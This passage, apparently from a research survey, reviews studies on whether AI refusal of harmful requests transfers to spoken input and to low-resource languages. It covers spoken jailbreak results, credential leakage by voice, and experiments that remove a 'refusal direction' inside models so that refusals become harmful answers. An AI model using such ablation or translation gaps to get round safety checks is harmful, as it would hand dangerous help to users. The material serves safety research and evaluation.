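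The second term differs from the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, because most of those errors don't affect the decision. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, ran one language model on transcripts from a large and a small version of Whisper. On questions about news topics, sentiment and common sense, the two pipelines agreed with a kappa of 0.93 to 0.98, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Whisper makes far more errors in some languages, though. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of models that accept audio, found about 5 errors per 100 words in English and 82 in Bengali.

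A transcript also leaves out the speaker's tone and identity, and any background sounds. A child and an adult can ask how to use a power drill in the same words, but a good answer would tell the child to find an adult. To cover such cases, the bound needs a third term, the probability that the right decision for a spoken request differs from the right decision for its exact transcript.

How much this matters depends on the task. In *AHELM*, two of the three pipelines recognised emotions in television dialogue better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which processes the audio directly (55–57% against 47%), presumably because the words revealed the emotions. On sarcasm, the pipelines did worse than Gemini, at 56–58% against 66%.

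### Pipelines and direct speech models

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pipelines from models that reason over audio representations without a transcript. *AHELM* tested both kinds on spoken jailbreaks between February and June 2025, so its results are for models that are now old.

| System | Kind | Refusal rate |
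|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | Direct | 0.994 |
| Whisper-1 with GPT-4o | Pipeline | 0.989 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe with GPT-4o | Pipeline | 0.978 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | Direct | 0.511 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Direct | 0.250 |

The systems that scored 0.989 and 0.533 have different language models, so the gap between them doesn't show that pipelines are much safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have answered many of the same requests if they had been typed. GPT-4o Audio is a closer comparison for the GPT-4o pipelines, and it refused slightly more often than they did. However, the attacks came from earlier work on GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have patched that specific weakness.

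A fairer test gives one model the same request as text and as speech, because the text version is equivalent to a pipeline with perfect transcription. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in English and Chinese. Speech did little to reduce refusals of plainly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in text and 92.1% in clean speech. Jailbreaks reduced refusals in both channels, but more in text.

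However, when users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, format or save a credential such as an account number, it gave the credential back in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clean speech. The benchmark counts all of these as leaks, which is strict if the user only wants a number read back. Still, the words were the same in both channels, so the rule the model followed in text did not carry over to speech.

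Developers can also train on spoken examples. The model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) was fine-tuned on data that included spoken safety examples, and it refused all 520 direct harmful instructions given in a synthetic voice. The test included no harmless requests, so it could not measure over-refusal. Broader tests still show gaps. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pass rates for real-time voice models ranged from 72% to 95% across ten categories of risk.

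### A transcript inside the model

Direct speech models may behave like pipelines because they form something like a transcript internally. Billa compared Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a pipeline that feeds Whisper transcripts to the same Llama model. On the three tasks that can be solved from the words alone, agreement between the two systems, measured by kappa, was 0.75 to 0.93. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched pipeline, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.85.

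Billa then converted Ultravox's last-layer states at the audio positions into words. About a third of the resulting tokens appeared in the true transcript. A separate copy of Llama, given only this rough text, agreed closely with Ultravox on news topics (0.94) but hardly at all on sentiment (0.14). Deciding whether to refuse often requires more than the topic, as with the questions about lethal and safe doses, so the model must rely on more than this rough text.

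In another experiment, erasing the directions that predict the text reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions did much less damage. Billa concludes that the internal text is causally necessary. But guessing would get about half of the two-way sentiment questions right, so near-zero accuracy means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The erasure may have damaged its ability to write an answer as well as its understanding of the speech.

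### Where refusal depends on the language model

None of Billa's tasks involved refusal. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) looked for the part of a speech model that refusal depends on. They took 588 harmful prompts from text benchmarks, covering 14 categories of harm, and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read all the prompts aloud.

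They measured refusal by the first token of the answer:

margin = log(P(token that opens a refusal) / P(token that opens a compliant answer))

Refusals typically open with "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". A margin of 0 means the two kinds of opening are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7.

At each layer, they computed a refusal direction from the spoken prompts, then removed it from the states at that layer only. They tested five models. For four of them, including Qwen2.5-Omni, they computed the direction without any prompts from four categories (drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and fraud), then tested it on those categories. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers.

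| What they removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| One direction at the projector | −0.013 |
| 16 directions at the projector | −0.14 |
| One direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| One direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| One direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| One direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| One direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |

The change at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, or from odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal to slightly worse than even. Random directions had almost no effect. The largest effects in the other four models were also in the middle and late layers of the language model.

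Setting the encoder's whole output to zero changed the margin by −4.7, so the audio pathway does affect the margin despite the projector result. Foo and Lee computed the projector direction from an average over each clip, so they could have missed a signal confined to a few moments of speech.

They then gave the language model the same prompts as text and computed a second direction from those. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. In the reverse test, on written prompts, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so removing the text direction leaves about 65% of the length of the average difference between harmful and harmless speech (√(1 − 0.76²) = 0.65), but hardly any of the effect on refusal. Much of what is specific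 to the speech direction therefore seems to have little to do with refusal.

The image experiments also found a direction that controlled refusal in two channels, but most harmful images didn't shift the model's representations far enough along it to trigger refusal. Harmful speech apparently does in Qwen2.5-Omni, which refused all the harmful spoken prompts when Foo and Lee checked its answers.

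It is unclear whether the model inherited this mechanism from its text-only predecessor, because the text direction came from the language model inside the finished speech model, which audio training may have changed. DeSTA2.5, another of the five models, is better evidence of inheritance because its developers kept the language model frozen. It refused 87% of harmful spoken prompts, and only the original text model could have supplied that behaviour. However, DeSTA2.5 receives a written transcript along with the audio, so it is partly a pipeline that passes transcribed speech to a text model.

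*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the inherited refusal signal in the late layers.

### Information that a model has and information that it uses

Information is decodable at a layer if a classifier can read it from the model's states there, and causally used if changing it changes what the model does. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could tell harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but removing the direction they used barely moved the margin. A safety audit that relied on the classifier alone would have pointed to the wrong layer.

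A small effect at one layer doesn't prove that the information there is useless, because later layers may rebuild what the researchers removed. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin changed by −6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this result doesn't settle whether later layers rebuild the information.

The classifier may partly be detecting the form of the prompts, because the harmful ones were natural commands and the harmless ones came from templates. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. That is still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8, so the conclusion about location still holds, but −7.10 probably overstates how much of the effect comes from harm.

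The speech was also text read aloud word for word, so an internal transcript could explain the whole transfer. The result may not extend to hesitant or emotional speech. The effect doesn't depend only on shared wording, since 75% of it remained when the prompts were reworded. Three other synthetic voices gave the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector, but Foo and Lee tested no human recordings.

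Finally, moving the margin didn't always change the answer. The last column below gives the share of refusals that became harmful answers when Foo and Lee removed the direction.

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Original margin | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
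| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Much of the pattern may be explained by the higher margins that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with. After the change, they would still favour a refusal, by about 5.4 and 2.2. This is only a rough check, because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs. A model can also open with "Sure" and then give nothing harmful.

### Voices that change the right answer

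Models can also fail to use information they have when the speaker's voice should change the answer. Wang and colleagues took requests that are harmless in writing and changed only the speaker or the background. They also reminded each model that such cues might matter.

GPT-4o Audio gave every child a direct answer to requests suited to adults, such as the one about the drill. Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90% of the time when asked, but took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the voice in 83.1% of cases and acted on it in 39.5%. The rate at which it acted on the speaker's age rose to 85.0% when the prompt stated in words that the speaker was a child.

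So Gemini mostly had the relevant safety knowledge but didn't apply it to the speaker's voice. Making speech more like its transcript would not help, because the transcript doesn't contain the vocal cue. A pipeline that added a written note about the speaker might do better, but it would make new mistakes whenever it mistook an adult's voice for a child's. The children's voices were synthetic. For three other safety cues, including angry speech, using human recordings instead of synthetic ones changed the average results by about three percentage points.

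### Real voices in five languages

Recordings of people making harmful requests are scarce. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, recruited 52 researchers to record such requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Only half agreed to release their recordings, and many worried that others might identify their voices. The resulting benchmark, RedVox, combines dangerous requests with stereotypes that a model should not endorse.

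Across eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The gap came largely from open models. Voxtral's rate reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its rate in English.

In about three quarters of the test items behind these averages, the harmful request was in writing and the audio contained only silence or noise. The English set also included prompts that the other languages lacked. The figures show a language gap in models that accept speech, but some of that gap may come from how the models handle written requests.

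Savoldi and colleagues also compared the channels and found that unsafe or borderline answers were most common when the harmful part was spoken, at 10% to 44% depending on the model. In most of the open models, even adding silence to a written request made such answers more common, much as a blank image can change refusal. The comparison between speech and text is less exact than VoxSafeBench's because the spoken and written requests differed in wording, and the spoken ones still had a written follow-up question.

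This may be why Savoldi and colleagues found speech riskier while Wang and colleagues found little loss. The choice of models matters too. Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal gave the most unsafe answers in RedVox but were not in VoxSafeBench. Qwen3-Omni was in both and did well on harmful requests in each.

OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers in RedVox, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Better speech recognition could turn some of those into refusals and others into harmful answers.

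## Languages: how far one refusal direction reaches

Refusal should transfer more easily between languages than between other input channels, because a written request goes through the same layers in English or Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions from different languages are nearly parallel, and that a direction from one language controls refusal in others. However, the models they tested still answered most harmful requests written in Yoruba.

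### One direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts with machine translations into 13 other languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. The three models they examined most closely complied with fewer than 30% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba, where compliance ranged from 57% to 83%.

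In a causal test, removing the English refusal direction from the models' internal states while they processed requests in other languages almost eliminated refusal in all the safety-aligned languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B still worked without the English direction, as its MMLU score fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. In the opposite test, adding a direction brought harmful compliance close to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced harmful compliance only from 58% to 28%.

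These experiments show that refusal in each language depends on a shared direction. They don't show that harmful requests in each language move the model far enough along it. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the remaining failures is the poor separation of harmful and harmless prompts mentioned in the first section, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts of its own class and b its average distance to prompts of the other class. The score is the average of

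(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the classes are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, which fits the explanation. But it was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher score in Yoruba than in German. The score therefore doesn't predict which languages will fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

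Part of the problem is that the silhouette score counts all variation between prompts. Suppose representations have 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the harmful and harmless averages are 6 apart along one of them. A threshold on that dimension would classify 99.9% of prompts correctly, but the silhouette score would be only about 0.01, because the typical distance between two prompts is √2000 = 44.7 within a class and √2036 = 45.1 between classes.

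### How parallel directions can fail

Two faults can occur even when the directions are parallel. The example in the first section had a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a rule that refused everything scoring above 5.3. Suppose that in another language the harmless requests lie at (1, 2) and (4, 3), and the harmful ones at (1.6, 2.8) and (4.6, 3.8). Their averages, (2.5, 2.5) and (3.1, 3.3), differ by (0.6, 0.8), which is parallel to the English direction. But the two classes overlap along that direction, because one harmful request scores 3.2 and one harmless request scores 4.8.

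In a third language, the classes are well separated along the same direction, but all the scores are lower than in English.

| Language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Refused above 5.3 | Refused after adding 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.6, 3.0 | 6.4, 9.2 | Both harmful | Both harmful, one harmless |
| Overlapping | 2.2, 4.8 | 3.2, 5.8 | One harmful | Both harmful, one harmless |
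| Shifted | 0.2, 0.6 | 3.0, 4.0 | None | Both harmful |

Adding 2.5 completely fixes the shifted language, but no constant can fix the overlapping one, because any constant that makes the model refuse the harmful request at 3.2 also makes it refuse the harmless one at 4.8.

The causal tests can't distinguish these cases. Removing the direction sets every score to zero, so refusal disappears in all three languages. Adding 6 to every score makes the model refuse everything, which looks like a success if researchers test only harmful requests.

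### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language with very few resources in the original study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful compliance | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
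| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Here the silhouette score does follow compliance fairly closely, and Yoruba scores much lower than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The English direction clearly affects refusal in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model still answers more than two fifths of harmful requests. The figures cover only harmful requests, so we can't tell how many harmless ones the model would have refused.

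Ivanova also took directions from the new languages and removed them while the model processed other languages. The Belarusian direction worked about as well as the English one on most target languages. Removing the Bashkir direction hardly changed compliance in English (from 5% to 6%) and reduced compliance in Bashkir itself from 88% to 72%, although removing a refusal direction should increase compliance.

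Raw changes are hard to compare when a model already complies with 92% of requests. Ivanova therefore divides the increase by the largest increase possible:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Her conclusion that directions from poorly aligned languages have no reliable effect on any target is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, an effect of 0.63, and from 5% to 33% in English, an effect of 0.30. The Belarusian direction, which she describes as transferring broadly, had an effect of only 0.13 on Bashkir.

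The Bashkir direction may have failed more because of how it was extracted than because of what the model represents. If the model answers nearly all harmful requests in a language, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts may reflect their subject matter more than refusal. The choice of layer also matters. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, but the two were more similar around layers 35 to 40.

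The translations are another source of doubt. Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and she is least confident about Bashkir. Some of the compliance in Bashkir could therefore come from prompts that were no longer clearly harmful after translation.

### Four African languages and local wording

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, extends Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English prompts that models should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts, then rewrote them as people in their communities might phrase them, keeping the harmful intent.

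For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction the result contained:

retained share = (r_target · r_English) / (r_English · r_English) = cosine similarity × (length of r_target / length of r_English)

A language that reproduced the English direction in full would retain 100%. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the share retained was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and with literal translations it was negative in six. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27% with literal translations and 28% with local wording.

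The Swahili and English refusal directions in Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.46. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports similar values, typically 0.4 to 0.6, between the directions for different kinds of refusal within a single model.

The near-zero figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the harmless prompts came from different datasets. The Twi prompts came from an English–Twi parallel corpus, the Hausa and Swahili prompts from a multilingual instruction dataset, and the English prompts from a third source. Each harmful-minus-harmless difference therefore reflects the styles of two datasets as well as the harmfulness of the content. PolyRefuse avoids this problem by using translations of the same prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues also used a fixed layer and didn't test whether changing the states there would change refusal.

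Some of the prompts also hardly call for refusal. The published examples include a request for an antidepressant prescription and a question about whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation. A weak refusal signal is appropriate for the defamation question.

The difference vectors for the literal and local versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model gives the two versions similar meanings. However, both vectors are computed by subtracting the same harmless average, which makes them similar almost automatically. Suppose all the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones by 10 units in style, and each version adds 1 unit in its own direction. The two vectors are then (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 100/101 = 0.99, even though the parts specific to each version are orthogonal.

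Local wording changed the retained share by at most about three percentage points. In Hausa it lowered the share in all three models, but in Amharic it raised the share slightly in Qwen. The main finding is that both versions contained little of the English direction.

The models' answers suggest several causes. Qwen misidentified a Twi prompt as Wolof and replied in French, and Mistral answered an Amharic prompt with a string of non-words. In these cases, the models failed to read the request or write the language. But Mistral understood a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods well enough to offer to find one.

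### A missing distinction or a misplaced threshold

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plentiful web text, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

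Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model usually complied with the harmful ones. However, harmful prompts scored lower in the six poorly resourced languages, so fewer reached the range that triggers refusal (the shifted case in the table above). Adding the direction restored much of the refusal, but these languages needed more of it.

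They then trained a classifier on the internal states and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. They added the direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%.

A misplaced threshold doesn't explain every failure. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen, the classifier had recognised 68% of such requests, and the model answered them even with the refusal direction added. In Amharic, the extreme case, the classifier recognised 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse most of those, which made up 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests.

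The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that don't resemble the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They used XSTest, which contrasts harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. (Their method section describes both groups as safe, which appears to be a slip.) They trained classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's states for English prompts and applied them to nine other languages.

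With easy harmless prompts, the AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. With the look-alike prompts, it stayed above 0.96 in French, Spanish, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Arabic, but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic (chance is 0.5). A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed a similar pattern. In Swahili, Telugu and Amharic, the classifier may therefore be recognising the subject or style of a request more than the harm in it.

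Poor translation in general is unlikely to explain the drop in AUROC. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese did about equally well, but the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. The translations may still have lost double meanings, which many XSTest prompts depend on. For example, a translator might render "kill" with a word that applies only to living things, and translating it back would still produce "kill". The prompt would then look fine in English even if it was strange or violent in Telugu.

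Languages whose words the model splits into more tokens also tended to do worse, but with only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate this from the amount of training text. Hindi is a counterexample, because Qwen splits Hindi words about as finely as Amharic ones, but the AUROC for Hindi fell by only 0.07.

### One model under several measures

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare results for the same model and language. All the figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

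| Measure | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| English refusal direction retained, literal prompts (Oppong and colleagues) | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| AUROC with easy harmless prompts (Balani and Panda) | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC with look-alike harmless prompts (Balani and Panda) | 0.786 | 0.561 |

An English-trained classifier separates easy prompts almost perfectly, so a model can still have information about harm when the retained share is near zero. It may still fail to recognise harm in difficult cases. In Swahili, the most likely explanation is that the scores are too low to trigger refusal and also overlap when harmless requests sound dangerous. In Amharic, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests almost disappears when their wording is similar, so recalibration can help only with blatantly harmful requests.

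Refusal rates depend as much on the model as on the language. Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and 72.7% of Amharic ones on the same test where Qwen refused very few. Oppong and colleagues didn't test Gemma, so their conclusion may not apply to models with better multilingual training.

Even the refusal rates depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma complied with 56.6% of harmful Yoruba requests, while Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 66.6%, so it could have complied with at most 33.4%. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and gave them to a safety classifier. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which they found tended to overcount refusals compared with human labels. A high refusal rate can also be a sign of confusion. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between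 them.

### When culture changes the right answer

All these comparisons assume that a translated request deserves the same decision as the original. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways culture can matter. It can change the input X, as with a plan to defraud tenants through *jeonse*, the Korean system of lump-sum housing deposits. Such a plan is harmful anywhere, and the model only has to recognise its local form. Culture can also change the labelling function f. Chrysanthemums are an acceptable gift in many countries but signify death in France, so suggesting them is good advice in one place and bad in another.

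LoDNA tests only the first kind, because its writers had to keep the harmful intent. Many of the changes are small. The local version of one Swahili request for a fake bank account replaces one word for "fake" with another. Some rewrites accidentally change the meaning. A Hausa question about whether American Indians are genetically inferior became a question about people from India who were born in America.

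Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence on local harms. They tested their classifier on IndoSafety, which includes prompts about religious, ethnic and political tensions in Indonesia. Native speakers wrote or checked these prompts. The classifier caught about 95% of the harmful prompts, while the unmodified models refused only 6% to 16%. The harmless prompts were again ordinary instructions, so the classifier didn't have to tell a harmful request about religious conflict from a history student's question.

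Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) wrote the same prompts in English and in seven Southeast Asian languages for *SEA-SafeguardBench*, to separate the effect of language from that of culture. They asked 20 models to classify the prompts as safe or harmful and scored them on a 100-point scale that combines missed harm and false alarms. Scores were lower in the local language than in English by 5.7 points on general prompts and by 5.4 to 6.1 points on cultural ones, so the language penalty was about the same whether or not the subject was local.

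Culture had a separate effect even in English. GPT-4o scored 98.9 on everyday cultural prompts but 65.2 on requests for content that encourages things people in a particular country should not do. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the measure depends on how many prompts are harmful, and the annotators disagreed on more prompts in the second set. For example, they were divided over criticism of Thailand's royal family. Insulting the family is illegal but criticising it is not, though some Thais still find criticism unacceptable. No single f is correct for such requests, even within one country.

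It is hard to say how many refusal decisions vary in this way. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, labelled 975 norms as universal and 2,348 as specific to one of 49 countries. Two further annotators mostly agreed on the labels, with a kappa of 0.78 on a sample of 100. But the researchers chose how many norms of each kind to collect, and breaking many of the local ones, such as the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, calls for advice rather than a refusal. Laws on blasphemy, drugs and insults to a monarch affect refusal more directly. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, applies regional legal constraints in such cases according to the user's locale.

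The user's locale matters here rather than the language of the request, because language is a poor guide to locale. A request in Spanish may come from Madrid or Mexico City, and a visitor to Bangkok may ask about Thai law in English. Matching representations across languages removes one clue about where the user is, but keeping them separate wouldn't reliably show the user's location either.

The translation theorem can't be used to detect such differences in labels if both countries have the same share of harmful requests. But as with the slurs discussed earlier, if the representation omits the country, any rule based on it will misjudge these requests in one country or the other. A developer could avoid this by giving the model the user's location, and then use the shared refusal direction for requests that should get the same decision everywhere.

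## Training refusal at the layer where languages converge

Domain-adversarial training changes a model until the input channel can't be identified from its representations. This may be unnecessary for languages, because models already represent translations of a request similarly at some layer. *LASA* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) looks for the layer where this similarity is strongest and trains the model to recognise harm there. Although the training used only English, Chinese and Korean, one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests in Swahili fell to 13%, compared with about 50% under other training methods.

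### Choosing the layer

LASA, short for Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, starts with requests translated into several languages and records their internal states at every layer. It groups the states first by request, so that all translations of one request belong together, and then by language. Each grouping gets a silhouette score, the measure from the previous section that is high when states lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. The chosen layer has the largest value of

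silhouette score by request − silhouette score by language

Suppose a middle layer represents two English requests at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and their Swahili translations at (0, 1) and (4, 1). Each state is 1 away from its translation and on average 4.06 away from the two versions of the other request, so the score by request is (4.06 − 1) / 4.06 = 0.75. Each state is 4 away from the other request in the same language and on average 2.56 away from the two states in the other language, so the score by language is (2.56 − 4) / 4 = −0.36. The score by request minus the score by language is 1.11. If a later layer puts the requests 1 apart and the languages 4 apart, the difference is −1.11.

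The middle layer in this example is far from invariant. Its second coordinate identifies the language with certainty, so a discriminator would reach 100% accuracy and the divergence would be 1. But a refusal rule that uses only the first coordinate still transfers perfectly. LASA depends on its classifier finding such a rule. Training in three languages should help, because a rule that relies on features specific to one language would make mistakes in the others.

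The score used to choose the layer also doesn't measure harmfulness, so a high-scoring layer could still have similar representations for questions about lethal and safe doses.

In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states group by language in the layers near the input and output, and by request in the middle layers. The layer chosen for training is 14 of 32. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the chosen layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. Yang and colleagues' example translations include Swahili and Bengali, so they may have chosen the layer using languages that they left out of the later training.

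### A classifier that writes a note to the model

Next, Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small neural network to classify requests as harmful or harmless from the model's states at the chosen layer. When this classifier flags a request, the system adds a short note before the reply saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise the model answers as usual. Finally, they train the model itself on good and bad replies, with the classifier's output available to it.

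Harmful compliance then has two sources:

harmful compliance = P(missed) × P(comply | missed) + P(flagged) × P(comply | flagged)

The second term, harmful requests that the classifier recognises but the model still answers, can be large. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered most such requests in Amharic, even with the refusal direction added. Training the model to act on a written note can reduce this term. The first term depends on whether the classifier recognises harm in languages it was not trained on.

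### Results in ten languages

Yang and colleagues tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and on a translation of the English set HarmBench. They compared LASA with six other training methods that used the same three languages. Each cell below shows harmful compliance before training, after the best of the six methods for that cell, and after LASA.

| Model and test | Swahili | Bengali | Average of ten languages |
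|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56% / 44% / 13% | 27% / 11% / 5% | 12.5% / 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 86% / 56% / 25% | 52% / 14% / 16% | 25.1% / 7.5% / 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 46% / 19% / 8% | 39% / 9% / 5% | 21.0% / 3.4% / 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 58% / 23% / 16% | 65% / 15% / 17% | 28.4% / 4.3% / 3.9% |

Swahili is a hard test because it is unrelated to any of the three training languages, and Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusal transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. With the other methods, Qwen complied with 44% to 57% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail.

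Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. On HarmBench, LASA's whole advantage over ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, came from Swahili. In the other nine languages, Qwen complied with an average of 2.1% of prompts with ORPO and 3.4% with LASA, and Llama with 2.2% and 2.6%. Judging by the percentages, each language appears to have had about 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in Swahili on MultiJail is too large to be chance.

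The exact Swahili figures are less certain than the others. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people who checked 200 of its verdicts agreed with 96.5% of them overall but only 80% in Swahili.

The results also don't show how often LASA refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores on general tests hardly changed, which rules out blanket refusal. But Balani and Panda found that harm classifiers can do much worse in Swahili when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Whenever LASA's classifier mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, LASA's note would tell the model to refuse.

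The best evidence that the layer matters comes from moving the classifier. Llama's average compliance was 2.8% with the classifier at the chosen layer and 8.0% with it at the last layer, which is worse than the 4.4% for the best method without a classifier. Three other layers near the input or output also did worse than the chosen one. These results support using a middle layer, but they don't show that the silhouette rule finds the best one. The final training method mattered less, changing the averages by at most 1.2 percentage points.

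LASA also did poorly when the model had to infer the harm. It cut compliance from 29% to 3% on harmful requests written partly in emoji whose meaning was plain. When the emoji only hinted at the meaning, compliance fell from 33% to 11%, which was no better than with ordinary fine-tuning (10%) and worse than with ORPO (4%). In one such case, the model misread a string of emoji about buying illegal drugs as a scenario about assessing risks. The classifier can't detect a meaning that the model hasn't worked out by the chosen layer.

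### Harm recognition and general ability in Swahili

The classifier's accuracy in Swahili depends on how well the underlying model understands the language. Yang and colleagues compared it with each model's accuracy on a Swahili version of MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and fitted the curve

harm recognition = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × MMLU accuracy))

where c is the ceiling and b sets how quickly recognition approaches it. With invented values of a = 2, b = 6 and c = 0.95, raising MMLU accuracy from 25% to 35% raises harm recognition from 53% to 72%, while going from 45% to 55% raises it only from 82% to 88%. For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve had an R² of 0.988, meaning that it accounted for 98.8% of the variation between them.

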